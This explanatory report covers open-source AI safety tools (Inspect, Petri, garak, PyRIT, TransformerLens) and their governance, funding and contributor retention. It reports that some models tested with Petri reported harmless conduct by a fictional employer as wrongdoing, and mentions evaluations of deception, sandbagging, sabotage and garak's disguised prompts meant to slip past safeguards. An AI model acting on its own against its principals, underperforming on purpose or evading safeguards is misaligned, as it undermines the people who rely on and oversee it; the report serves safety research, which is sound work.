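# Open-source contribution to AI safety tooling: governance, contributor retention and the risk of misuse

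## What is open-source AI safety tooling, and how does outside contribution work?

AI safety tooling is software and data for testing, inspecting, auditing or filtering AI models to find or reduce harm. One tool sends dangerous requests to a chatbot and counts the refusals. Another lets a researcher read the numbers inside a model while it runs, and others flag abusive messages on a social network. Much of this software is open source, meaning its owners publish it under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and redistribute it for any purpose.

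A contributor is anyone whose code, documentation, data or bug report enters such a project. An outside contributor is someone who is not an employee or contractor of the group running the project. Maintainers are the people with authority to review, accept and release changes.

The field is young. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described Inspect as the first such platform from a state-backed body and invited others to adapt and build on it. By the end of that year, the institute had counted over 50 contributors, including other safety institutes and AI companies. Its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* later reported more than 240. Neither count measures how much each contributor did or how many returned.

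### Code, weights and test data

Whether software is open source depends on its licence, not its price. Bertucio de Hollembeak points out in *Releasing and consuming open source* that users of a free tool without an open-source licence may have no right to modify it or pass it on. Code with such a licence is still open source even if it has no documentation, support or community. The usual reference is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), which lists ten conditions for a licence. For example, the licence must allow redistribution and modified versions, and the source code must come in the form a programmer would want to edit.

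AI models fit this scheme badly. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input into an output. Somebody who downloads them can run the model and often adjust it, but cannot see how it was trained. The Open Source Initiative therefore asks that an "open source" model also come with the code that trained it and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A model is "open-weight" if only its weights are public. ROOST, a nonprofit that distributes safety tools, lists Shieldstral, a small classifier from the French company Mistral that screens text and images, as open-weight under the Apache 2.0 licence.

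A project can publish its evaluation code but keep the test questions private. Public questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well on material they have already seen. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) call this a persistent problem in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. But they also report that researchers restrict access to private test sets in different ways, and that the maintainers of an open project have trouble getting results on them at all.

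### The main kinds of tool

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and an evaluation framework is the machinery for writing and running such tests. Inspect is a framework. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, a test has three parts:

- a dataset, usually a table of prompts, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading;
- one or more solvers, the steps that put the prompt to the model and collect its output, perhaps after asking it to reason first and to criticise its own draft;
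- a scorer, which compares the output with the answer.

The documentation's worked example tests whether a model can follow what other people believe. In one short story, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. The expected answer is "pantry", but a model may add an explanation, so the scorer uses a language model to grade the reply instead of matching text. Users can run the same file on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by changing one line of the command.

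Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for that framework, and it had over 200 by 2026. They include GPQA (scientific knowledge), Cybench (offensive hacking skill) and AgentHarm (whether a model's safeguards hold). The UK AI Security Institute says that before Inspect Evals existed, each organisation kept its own versions of published tests, so teams repeated one another's work and nobody outside checked it.

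Writing tests by hand is slow. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that automates much of this work by using two models to test a third, the target. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" in plain language. For example, it might say that the target should advise a wealth-management firm and find files showing that tomorrow's update will make it push risky investments on every client. An "auditor" model creates the scenario, plays the user, simulates the tools and converses with the target over many turns. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A "judge" model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, such as deception of the user.

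For Petri's launch, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Five models each served as auditor and as judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" by a fictional employer even when the conduct was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful for comparing models but rarely as absolute values, and it found slight evidence that some judges favour models from their own family. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit.

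An interpretability library lets researchers examine a model's internals, whereas all of the tools above question it from outside. TransformerLens lets them store, edit, remove or replace a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) as it runs. A researcher who suspects that one component handles names, for example, can disable it and see whether the answer changes. The library works with more than 9,000 open models. Neel Nanda wrote it after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found very little public software for this work. Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it.

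Red-teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) built a scanner for this called *garak*, which they compare to Nmap, a program that sends packets to a computer network and analyses the responses. In garak, "probes" send prompts, up to thousands in a run, and "detectors" judge the replies. One probe asks for malicious code. Another checks whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist, since a criminal could register the invented name and wait for downloads. A third component rewords or encodes the prompts to see whether a disguised version gets through. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors are the weak point. Those that search for keywords catch only known failures, so garak also uses trained classifiers. *PyRIT* (2024) describes a comparable framework from Microsoft and reports that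 the company's own red team used it in more than 100 operations.

ROOST's tools are a borderline case under the definition, because they filter a platform's content whether a person or a machine wrote it. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* describes Osprey as a rules engine that detects and stops abuse in real time, whose users include Bluesky, Discord and Matrix, and Coop as a console where staff review difficult cases. Neither began as a volunteer project. According to Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, ROOST bought and open-sourced the technology of a company called Cove, and helped Discord open-source its own tools.

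### Why share a tool?

Governments, nonprofits, AI companies and academics use many of the same tools. The UK institute runs its own evaluations on Inspect, and other government bodies have adopted it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code back. Anthropic uses Petri, which is also built on Inspect, to assess its new models, and the UK institute uses it to test whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. Academic researchers rely on the same packages, often because they lack an engineering team.

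The alternative to sharing tools is for everyone to build their own. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that the fast growth of safety tools has produced duplicates that often don't work together, which makes safety measures slower and more expensive to deploy. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests the most capable models, says it had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework before abandoning it after a three-month trial of Inspect.

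Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists four arguments for the move and four against. In favour, it argues that teams would stop solving the same problems separately, such as building secure sandboxes (sealed environments in which a model can run code without doing damage). They could also discuss methods in shared terms and exchange tests without rewriting them, which Apollo had found painful in earlier collaborations. The fourth argument was that Apollo believed in open tools on principle.

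The drawbacks were just as concrete:

- Apollo would lose control over design. Its own framework enforced type safety, a discipline that catches certain programming errors early, and Inspect did not.
- A general tool carries features that a narrow one can leave out, and with them more complexity to debug.
- New features would depend on somebody else's priorities.
- Moving the existing tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs.

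Inspect's maintainers seem to have been the deciding factor for Apollo. They often gave good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and many features Apollo requested arrived the next morning. Apollo concluded that the team would keep the software going for at least a few years. The case for sharing therefore depends partly on one unusually responsive group of maintainers, and it would weaken if that group lost its funding or interest. Apollo also didn't publish any measure of time saved. The UK institute now quotes it as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", but Apollo was originally referring to features it expected Inspect to add.

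Sharing also creates a risk for the whole field. If hundreds of researchers use one implementation of a test and it contains a mistake, they all get the same wrong number. Abbas and colleagues list this among the risks of their repository, along with the chance that everybody ends up measuring the same things. The remedy for mistakes is for users to find them and get them fixed.

### A bug fix from report to release

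In a hypothetical case, a doctoral student runs a multiple-choice chemistry test from Inspect Evals on a new model, and it scores surprisingly poorly. She reads the logs and finds that the model often chose the right option but wrote it as "(C)", while the scorer recognises only a bare "C". The test therefore understates the model's ability, which is a bad way for a safety test to be wrong. To contribute a fix, she follows Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*.

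1. She opens an issue, a public note on the project's page that describes the fault, and assigns it to herself so that nobody else starts on it.
2. She makes a fork, her own copy of the project, and changes the scorer there. The change takes four lines.
3. She adds a unit test, a small program that feeds the scorer the text "(C)" and fails unless the scorer accepts it. She also runs the real evaluation on a few questions and reads the transcripts. Because her change can alter results, she raises the test's version number, so that nobody compares old scores with new ones unawares.
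4. She runs the project's standard checks on her machine and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to bring her change into the main copy.
5. Automated checks run the project's test suite, leaving out the slow tests, and a language model writes a first review. She corrects what it rightly finds.
6. A maintainer reads the code, usually within a couple of days, asks for changes and perhaps makes small ones directly.
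7. The maintainer merges the change into the main copy.
8. The fix reaches most users with the next release, the numbered version that they install. Releases can be frequent: the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) page lists ten for the Inspect framework between 3 and 26 September 2026.

Some projects close part of this route to outsiders. By November 2026, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), Inspect Evals accepted pull requests only from contributors it had already approved. Anyone else could report a fault and upload the logs that showed it.

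The maintainer's work has just begun at step four, when the student's is nearly over, and little of it consists of reading four lines of code. Software can confirm that a program runs, but not that a test still measures what it should. Abbas and colleagues describe the manual checks this requires at Inspect Evals. Somebody reads logs to make sure that a capable model or a human could complete the tasks and that no broken tool is lowering scores. Somebody also runs leading models on part of a test and compares the result with the published one. A gap of more than 5% calls for an investigation, and such gaps are fairly common because the original researchers often leave out settings that affect the score. When the code changes, somebody has to repeat the manual checks.

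Contributors often test on a random subset, capped at $100 or at 10–20% of the data, because a full run costs too much. This makes bugs harder to detect. If the subset has 100 questions and the model gets half of them right, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. That is about as large as the tolerance, so the maintainer can't distinguish a small bug from chance by the score alone and has to go back to the logs. The project has to keep checking the test for as long as anyone uses it, even if the contributor wrote the patch in an afternoon and never returned.

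### The same terms for everyone

Maintainers can reject a pull request, but they can't restrict who uses the code or for what purpose. Two of the Open Source Initiative's ten conditions forbid a licence to discriminate against any person or group, or against any field of activity. The Initiative says these conditions help open source grow by letting the widest range of people contribute and making businesses feel part of the community. A licence that allowed use "for defensive purposes only" would therefore not qualify as open source.

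Open access matters little for most software, but a safety tool often contains a working description of how to make a model misbehave. Developers and attackers can use the same garak probe to find a chatbot's weaknesses, and the scanner can also generate new attacks against models that resist the stock ones. The people who build these tools know this. Abbas and colleagues call evaluation tools "inherently dual-use", meaning that they can be used to protect or to harm, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) applies to PyRIT the maxim that a more powerful tool can do more good or more damage. Someone who wants to know which model gives the best answers about poisons can download the chemistry scorer's code, take it apart and run it on any model they choose without permission, just as the student who repaired it could.

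## Why do outsiders contribute, and how do projects bring them in?

The student who repaired the chemistry scorer needed it to work for her own experiment. Other people improve tools they have no immediate use for, perhaps to learn, impress an employer, enjoy themselves or make AI less dangerous. Most of the evidence about these motives comes from open source in general. Contributors to safety tools have made only a handful of public statements about them, mostly while asking for money or vouching for a project. Such statements can illustrate a motive but can't show how common it is.

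The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) pools the results of 41 earlier studies of open source and related settings such as citizen science. It measures how strongly each motive correlates with the work people do and, separately, with their stated plan to continue. In the table, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

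| Motive | Correlation with work done | Correlation with plan to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling part of the community | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Reputation | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Money | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Enjoyment | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Helping others | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Own use, or repaying help | 0.16 (not reliably above zero) | 0.25 |
| Skills and career | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The correlations with effort are weak. Even a sense of belonging accounts for only about 8% of the variation in effort between people (the correlation squared). Effort may also lead to a sense of belonging, rather than the reverse, since somebody who has spent two years on a project will probably feel part of it.

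### Needing the tool

METR built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code "to run larger and more complex evaluations", according to a statement from METR's Mischa Spiegelmock that the UK AI Security Institute published. Open source has many similar cases. *maintaine.rs* (Vidal, 2025), a collection of maintainers' accounts, describes how the engineer Akihiro Suda began contributing to Docker, which packages programs in isolated containers, after he ran into problems with the way it handled files. He later became a maintainer without ever working for the company behind Docker.

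Suda may be unusual. In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) asked 242 open-source contributors in open-ended survey questions why they had started and why they continued. Needing the software was the most common reason for starting, at 29%, but only 21.7% gave it as a reason to continue. Somebody who wants one bug fixed has no reason to come back once it is fixed. Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest the same explanation for the weak figure in their table, though their category also includes people who feel they owe the project something, who may behave differently.

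### Learning, reputation and a career

Open-source contributors seem to accept that contributing helps their careers, but few say that is why they started. When Gerosa and colleagues showed people a list of possible motives, 93% agreed that they contributed to improve their skills, and 67% agreed that they wanted better career opportunities. In response to open questions, about 21% named learning as a reason for starting, and only 4% named their career. *Women's Participation in Open Source Software* (2021) reports that in a 2013 survey, 4% of women and 5% of men said they had joined to improve their careers. It also ranks reputation low as a motive for both groups.

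Career matters more to beginners. In the survey by Gerosa and colleagues, the odds of naming career as a reason to continue were ten times as high for contributors with at most three years' experience as for those with at least fifteen. *What Motivates Whom?* (Nirmani, Khalajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 208 software practitioners, 85 of whom had never contributed to open source. Learning was the top motivation in nearly every demographic group of these newcomers, and career often came second. However, most of the respondents came from a website that pays people to take surveys, and the newcomers could only say what would attract them, since they had not yet contributed.

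One engineer was unusually open about wanting his safety contributions to help his career. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a proposal on a website where donors fund individual projects, he sought about $15,000 a month to replace an industry salary. The failures he listed included not finding out whether he suited evaluation work and not building "career capital", meaning skills and standing that help with later jobs. Volunteering can lead to paid work. According to Arcadia Impact, which runs Inspect Evals, Matt Fisher joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and became its main senior engineer, on contract, the following January. But Fisher already had 20 years' experience, and a single hire is weak evidence of a beginner's chances.

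People have more reason to work for a reputation if others can see it. On platforms that display points, ranks or similar markers, Omidmand and Nosratabadi found a correlation of 0.35 between wanting a reputation and work done. They found no correlation on platforms without such markers. They classify GitHub, which hosts Inspect and Inspect Evals, as a platform with markers. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only three samples came from platforms without them.

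### Concern about AI risk

Concern about AI risk is the one motive specific to safety tools, and it has the least evidence behind it. Arcadia Impact has published statements from three contributors, including one from an AI safety student group at Harvard, and none mentions AI risk as a reason for contributing. This proves little, because Arcadia had asked them to support its project, not to explain why they contribute.

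In the general research, the motive closest to concern about AI safety is helping others or advancing a project's shared goals. This motive is closely associated with people's plans to continue contributing (0.53) but much less with the work they do (0.21). Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest that the gap may arise because volunteers have to find time outside their jobs and because people overstate motives that sound good. They found a larger gap for enjoyment, belonging and altruism combined than for reputation, career and money, but that difference is not statistically significant without one dissertation's extreme result, so it needs confirmation. If safety contributors behave like the people studied, a project that recruits by appealing to their concern should expect them to plan more work than they do.

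### A five-week cohort

Fixing a scorer can take an afternoon, but adding a new evaluation is a larger job. The contributor has to rebuild a published test from a paper and its research code, which Arcadia Impact calls "notoriously low quality". To help volunteers through this, Inspect Evals periodically organised them into five-week cohorts, each with one technical project manager for five to ten engineers. Abbas and colleagues, who ran the project, describe the stages:

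1. The first week is for onboarding. Volunteers get a specification that sets out what they must deliver each week.
2. Before writing the code, they write a plan that covers the test's scope, its method, how it will score answers and how they will verify it. The project manager and another volunteer review the plan.
3. They write the code and open a draft pull request, which the manager and a fellow volunteer also review. Working in pairs, volunteers run each other's tests on part of the data.
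4. They submit the final pull request with a report on the evaluation.

The plan is meant to catch mistakes while they are easy to fix. If a volunteer has misunderstood how the original researchers scored partial answers, a reviewer can correct one paragraph at the design stage. At the end of the programme, the same mistake could mean rewriting the scorer and paying for the test runs again. Reviews by other volunteers also leave the manager with less to check.

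The project applies its usual 5% tolerance to volunteers' results, along with its usual limits on partial test runs ($100 or 10–20% of the data). These limits work badly for tests of AI agents, which may contain only a few tasks that differ widely. An agent can fail every task it is given, and the contributor then has only the logs to work from.

Models can also give different answers to the same question, so one run may mislead. To decide how many repeats are enough, the project uses a rule from Evan Miller of Anthropic:

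E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here σᵢ² measures how much the model's score on a single question varies between runs, E[σᵢ²] is its average over all the questions, K is the number of runs, and Var(x̄) measures how much average scores vary between questions. The tester estimates both variances by running 100 random questions ten times each. Suppose E[σᵢ²] is 0.08 and Var(x̄) is 0.16. With one run, the noise is half as large as the differences between questions. With ten runs, it falls to 0.008, a twentieth of those differences, and more runs would add little. A volunteer who came to write code therefore also has to learn some statistics.

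Abbas and colleagues, who are experienced organisers, judge that cohorts can scale up contributions without lowering quality, but they didn't measure this effect. They don't report how many volunteers started, finished or returned, or compare them with volunteers who worked alone. Inspect Evals had more than 70 evaluations after eight months, but it had launched with dozens, and people outside the cohorts also contributed. The programme also needs more managers as it grows. At the stated ratio, 50 volunteers would need five to ten managers. A grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the coordination.

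### What contributors liked

People outside the cohorts could choose from a list of evaluations the project wanted, and maintainers answered their questions and reviewed their code. The three contributors Arcadia Impact quotes were happy with that help. Jay Chooi, from the Harvard group, said that reviews usually came within 24 hours and that each task was clearly scoped but had its own complexities. Pranshu, an engineer at the software company Cloudera, praised the documentation and said the work had deepened his understanding of evaluation frameworks. Anthony Duong reported that maintainers had reviewed five of his six pull requests within three business days and tested his changes themselves.

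Arcadia collected these statements for a $50,000 fundraising appeal. It says it included every statement it received, but people who had given up on the project were unlikely to write one. Arcadia also reports in the appeal that other users and contributors found slow responses a significant problem, and that it had therefore set a target of three days for a first reply. The praise is still a useful guide to what contributors notice. All three mentioned the maintainers' speed, and two said they had learned something.

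### Money and credit

Cohorts offer training and peers, whereas a bounty pays for a specified result. In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute announced a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Paid contributors still needed coordination. According to *announcing tara receive and give technical ai safety*, which introduces a training programme, one technical project manager in the bounty scheme ran three teams. Their evaluations covered strategic deception, the detection of artificial environments and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Unless its terms say otherwise, a bounty pays for new work but not for maintaining it.

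Contest prizes are riskier for contributors, because the losers work for nothing. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that money was associated with effort in open source (0.32) but hardly at all in the other settings they examined (0.05), which included crowdsourcing contests. Their explanation is that payment in open source usually means a job with hours set aside for the work, whereas a prize rewards only the winners. The 0.05 figure comes from three samples, and they call the comparison exploratory. A hackathon with prizes has the same drawback, and its deadline favours a working demonstration over the slow checks an evaluation needs.

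People who join through temporary schemes can stay for other reasons. In a survey by Gerosa and colleagues, five respondents had started through Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open-source projects. One gave the programme as a reason to continue, while the others now cited motives such as learning or enjoyment. The survey covered only current contributors, so it doesn't show how many people left when the summer ended.

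Academic credit attracts people who need publications. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) describe BigScience, an effort to build an open language model that drew more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries. Their motives included developing skills, publishing research and contributing to the wider community. BigScience built a model rather than a safety tool, but building a safety evaluation can also lead to a paper. After publication, contributors get little further credit for maintaining the code. Linåker and colleagues also cite research on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where users gather around a new release and soon move on to the next.

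A grant for a person's time, rather than for a finished product, can cover bug fixes and other work that prizes don't reward. Manifund's donors supported Duong this way, and he spent seven months working mainly on Inspect's features and bugs. Such grants cost much more than volunteer work, and funders have to trust the applicant before seeing results.

People running some projects worry that paying a few contributors will put off those who work for pleasure. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found no sign of this. In their data, people who were paid or valued money tended to enjoy the work slightly more. But companies may hire volunteers who already enjoy the work, so the finding can't show what would happen if a project began paying some of its volunteers.

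### What gets in a newcomer's way

Newcomers who want to contribute first have to find a project. In *open source ai safety projects*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reply says that several lists exist but none is both up to date and on topic. Another reply recommends Inspect, but a recommendation to one person doesn't replace a list.

Lack of machine learning knowledge is a further obstacle. *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries* (2024) cites a survey in which software developers new to machine learning struggled most with its concepts and mathematics. A good programmer may therefore be able to change a scorer but not tell whether the new scores make sense. Agent evaluations add practical difficulties because they often need containers and several pieces of outside software that can stop working together.

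In a survey by Nirmani and colleagues, newcomers rated clear contribution guidelines as extremely important, whatever their motive for contributing. They also wanted comments in the code and tended to prefer young projects in active development. From the maintainer's side, Suda advises setting aside easy tasks, showing appreciation and having clear rules about who decides. Easy tasks are scarce in a collection of evaluations, where a four-line change can alter published results. Inspect Evals gave each evaluation on its roadmap a difficulty score, but newcomers have had to begin with a bug report ever since the project restricted outside code.

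### Counting contributors

In November 2024, Allaire, the creator of the Inspect framework, reported in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that it had over 50 contributors. In June 2026, it had more than 240. That is an increase of roughly 190 people in 19 months, or about ten a month, which suggests that the framework kept attracting contributors long after its launch.

Both figures are cumulative, so they don't show how many contributors stayed. The total would have grown by 190 if ten people had arrived each month, fixed one bug each and left, or if all of them had stayed and kept contributing every week. Inspect would have ten active newcomers in any month in the first case, and 190 by the end in the second. To measure retention, someone would have to check how many of the original 50 were still contributing in June 2026, and do the same for each group that joined later.

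## Why do contributors and maintainers stay or leave?

The effect of a departure on a project depends on who leaves. A student who fixes one scorer and never returns leaves the project slightly better than she found it. An engineer who stops after months of steady work takes away knowledge of the code that reviewers spent time helping him acquire. A departing maintainer may hand the project to somebody else, but otherwise there may be nobody with the authority to accept contributions. A project can therefore stay healthy after losing nearly all its one-time contributors, but it can stall when one maintainer changes jobs, even if most of its regular contributors stay.

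### Coming back once and staying active

Retention is the share of contributors still active after a stated period. Suppose 40 people first contribute to an evaluation library between January and June. In the year after each person's first contribution, 18 of them contribute again, but only six do so in the last three months.

- Return rate: 18 / 40 = 45%
- Retention after a year: 6 / 40 = 15%

Researchers often use "retention" for both the return rate and the share of people still active. The return rate cannot fall over time, because anyone who has come back once stays counted, but the share still active can drop to zero.

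In *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how many early contributors returned to open-source frameworks for building AI agents. They counted people who first contributed within 180 days of a project's creation and checked whether they contributed again within the next 360 days. About 45% of 569 early contributors returned to LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Fewer than 35% returned to AutoGPT, an autonomous agent that became famous within weeks in 2023. Few people who had stayed away for 90 days came back. All 15 frameworks in the study were still prominent in 2026, so typical projects may do worse.

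Two Microsoft projects, Agent Framework and Semantic Kernel, had the highest return rates, at 69% and 68% respectively. But 58% and 42% of their early contributors showed signs of working for Microsoft, compared with an average of 15% across the frameworks. Employees come back because it is their job, so a high return rate in a company project is weak evidence of whether outsiders want to stay.

LangChain had almost no such help, since only 1.2% of its early contributors had a visible link to the company behind it. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people returned because they maintained products that depended on the library. An organisation like METR, whose platform depends on Inspect, has the same reason to keep contributing.

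None of the 15 frameworks is a safety project. Inspect's running total of contributors and the thanks in TransformerLens's release announcements don't show how many people contributed again. Both projects' commit histories are public, so anyone could calculate a retention rate from them, provided they separated paid staff from outsiders. Without that rate, we can only guess whether safety projects retain contributors better or worse than other software projects.

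### Who becomes a regular?

There is some evidence that projects with a social purpose keep more of their newcomers. *Do Good, Stay Longer?* (Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani, 2026) compared 190 such projects, including one that helps health workers track disease outbreaks, with 185 conventional ones, covering 92,721 contributors in all. In the median conventional project, 56.6% of contributors never made a second contribution, compared with 25.1% in the median social-purpose project.

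The paper describes this as retention 2.2 times as high, but 2.2 is the ratio between the shares who left. The shares who came back were 43.4% and 74.9%, so retention was about 1.7 times as high. That is still a large difference. Safety tools also have a purpose beyond the software, but they may differ in many ways from the social-purpose projects, which came from two registries of charitable and public-interest software. Ouf and colleagues found similar shares of company staff in both groups, but they didn't check how many contributors worked for charities.

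They also looked for early signs that a newcomer would become a "core" contributor, a member of the smallest group that together made 80% of a project's commits (saved changes to the code). About 8,800 people became core contributors. The best predictor was how many lines of code someone changed in their first 90 days, followed by how many files they touched. Given one future core contributor and one other person, the best model correctly picked the future core contributor about three-quarters of the time. This is partly circular, because core status is also defined by how much code people commit.

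Contributors who started slowly and then did more took a median of 21 weeks to become core contributors, compared with 51 to 60 weeks for those who began with a burst and tapered off. A project may be wrong to dismiss a quiet newcomer. But the comparison covers only people who eventually became core contributors, so it can't show that a slow start improves anyone's chances of becoming one.

*Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026) compared 2,001 newcomers who had joined open-source projects through events such as Google Summer of Code with 2,001 who had joined the same projects independently. The event recruits stayed for a median of 8.2 months and the others for 4.8. Everyone in the study had made at least three commits, so these figures exclude one-time contributors.

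The method may partly explain this gap. Ouf and Guizani excluded independent newcomers who were active during the events, and because the events recur every year, that rule may have removed many of the people who stayed longest. They also claim that a newcomer's first 12 weeks strongly indicate how long they will stay, but their numbers are inconsistent. Their rates for three patterns of early activity imply about 800 core contributors, while their overall rates imply about 430.

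Recruits who had a mentor stayed for a median of only 5.9 months. Since the mentoring programmes last about three months, many people seem to have stopped contributing soon after the mentoring ended. Recruits from events without mentors stayed for 9.8 months, but Ouf and Guizani acknowledge that this figure counts only those who carried on after the event. The cohorts at Inspect Evals were shorter still.

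### Why regulars stop

Established contributors often leave for reasons that have little to do with the project. *How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024) reports a survey of 80 contributors to Astropy, a software library for astronomers. Fifty-three had stopped contributing because their work had changed focus, for example when they graduated, changed career or left academia. Others mentioned conflicts or the difficulty of getting started. Better documentation might have helped those who struggled to get started, but not those whose work had changed.

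Astropy is a useful comparison for interpretability libraries and evaluation collections because researchers write much of its code while using it for their own studies. A common explanation for turnover in such projects is that research careers reward papers but not software maintenance. The survey is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a doctoral student who graduates into a job outside astronomy might have stopped contributing even if universities had given full credit for software.

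*Invisible Labor* (2025), a study of open-source work, found that contributors had left because they lost their funding, needed the time for better-paid work or moved to other open-source projects. Some had become frustrated with how a project was organised.

People sometimes contribute less to a project but stay involved. Among 7,640 contributors to six machine-learning libraries, *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries* found that long-term contributors moved towards fewer, steadier and less technical contributions. Maintainers who count only commits might think an experienced contributor is about to leave.

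Contributors who stop may come back. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) examined the breaks of more than 500 core developers. According to a summary by Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, every core developer took at least one break, and 45% disengaged completely for a year or more. Those who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of returning. A maintainer might therefore gain more from writing to a former regular contributor than from recruiting someone new who has to learn the code.

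### Seven months on Inspect

Anthony Duong's work on Inspect shows that a contributor can look secure in a project's records while his income is running out. The engineer had asked Manifund's donors for about $15,000 a month in place of an industry salary. He had already maintained other open-source tools for AI safety, including SAELens, which helps researchers study patterns inside language models.

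One donor, Marius Hobbhahn, gave him $10,000 for a month and then another $10,000 to cover a second month while they looked for longer-term funding. Duong carried on for seven months. By Duong's own count, maintainers merged 56 of his pull requests:

| Project | Merged pull requests |
|---|---|
| Inspect, the framework | 28 |
| Inspect Evals, the collection of tests | 25 |
| Inspect SWE | 2 |
| Inspect Scout | 1 |

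The total leaves out the documentation he wrote and the bugs he investigated but did not patch himself. He added features including a way to correct scores after a run and support for a Google model that operates a computer. He also wrote a package for running tests in remote sandboxes. Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri, based part of its own sandbox package on it.

Duong says he worked unpaid for five of the seven months. The two grants averaged about $2,860 a month over the whole period, or 19% of the salary he had hoped to replace. He asked for a third $10,000 grant and said he really wanted to continue.

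Duong stayed for five months after his money ran out, which is some evidence against the idea that short grants drive people away. But he stayed only because he could afford to, and many contributors can't. Month-by-month funding also made him spend time looking for the next grant. A retention study that checked on him in the seventh month would have counted him as retained, without showing that he might soon have to stop.

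Independent contributors also depend on funders that may close. EA Funds, a group of charitable grant-making funds, reported that its Long-Term Future Fund was closing when it announced its Transformative AI Fund. The new fund accepts applications from individuals and started with about $1 million. Someone in Duong's position may have to convince new people that the work matters, even when the project and its users haven't changed.

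### When the main developers leave

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a project's code without anyone who knows it. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, estimate it from a project's history. They score developers on each file by whether they created it and how many of its changes they made compared with everyone else. The top scorer counts as a main author of the file, and a file can have more than one. Their estimate is the smallest number of main authors who together account for at least half of the files.

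In a hypothetical library with 100 files and 37 contributors, Ana is the main author of 45 files, Ben of 20, and the other 35 people of one each. If Ana leaves, 55 files still have their main author. If Ben leaves too, only 35 do, which is fewer than half, so the truck factor is two. If Ana were the main author of 55 files, the truck factor would be one, however many people had written the rest.

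The truck factor could mislead in a collection such as Inspect Evals, where each volunteer may write the files for a separate test. Dozens of people would then count as main authors, so the truck factor would be high. But the collection might depend on two or three people who can review a new test, investigate a strange score and publish a release.

Most popular open-source projects have a low truck factor, which is the number of main developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. Avelino and colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects and found that 57% had a truck factor of one and another 25% had a truck factor of two. In 315 projects (16%), all the main developers had left at some point. Of these, 128 (41%) survived because new main developers took over.

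Nourry and colleagues repeated the study with 36,464 projects, many of them much less popular, and got a much worse result. Nearly 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered. Popularity probably explains some of the difference, but so does the definition of leaving. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone only if the project received a commit at least a year after that person's last one, so a project where everyone stopped at about the same time didn't count as abandoned. Nourry and colleagues counted anyone who had made no commits for a year, which seems to include those projects.

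The two studies also disagree about age. Projects that recovered were younger than those that didn't in the 2019 study and older in the 2024 one, so the studies give no good reason to expect an established safety tool to be more likely to recover than a new one. Both found that recovery usually depends on a single new developer. In the 2019 study, 64% of recoveries came within a year of the loss.

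Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of the people who had taken over projects. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that they used the software themselves. This is encouraging for a tool like Inspect, which many organisations need. The obstacles included lack of time and, for five people, difficulty getting permission to change the main repository because its owners were absent or had abandoned it. A project can easily avoid the permission problem by giving a second person access before anyone needs it.

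Some of the rescuers thought the truck factor mattered little for a project with a company behind it. But institutional backing can also fail. The Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional scans, had six main developers and the support of a nonprofit. Five of the six made their last commits before May 2014, and the sixth stopped in June 2015. The nonprofit had stopped updating its website and social media accounts in 2014. Avelino and colleagues don't show that one event caused the other, but a truck factor of six offers less protection if all six people depend on the same source of support.

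### TransformerLens changes hands

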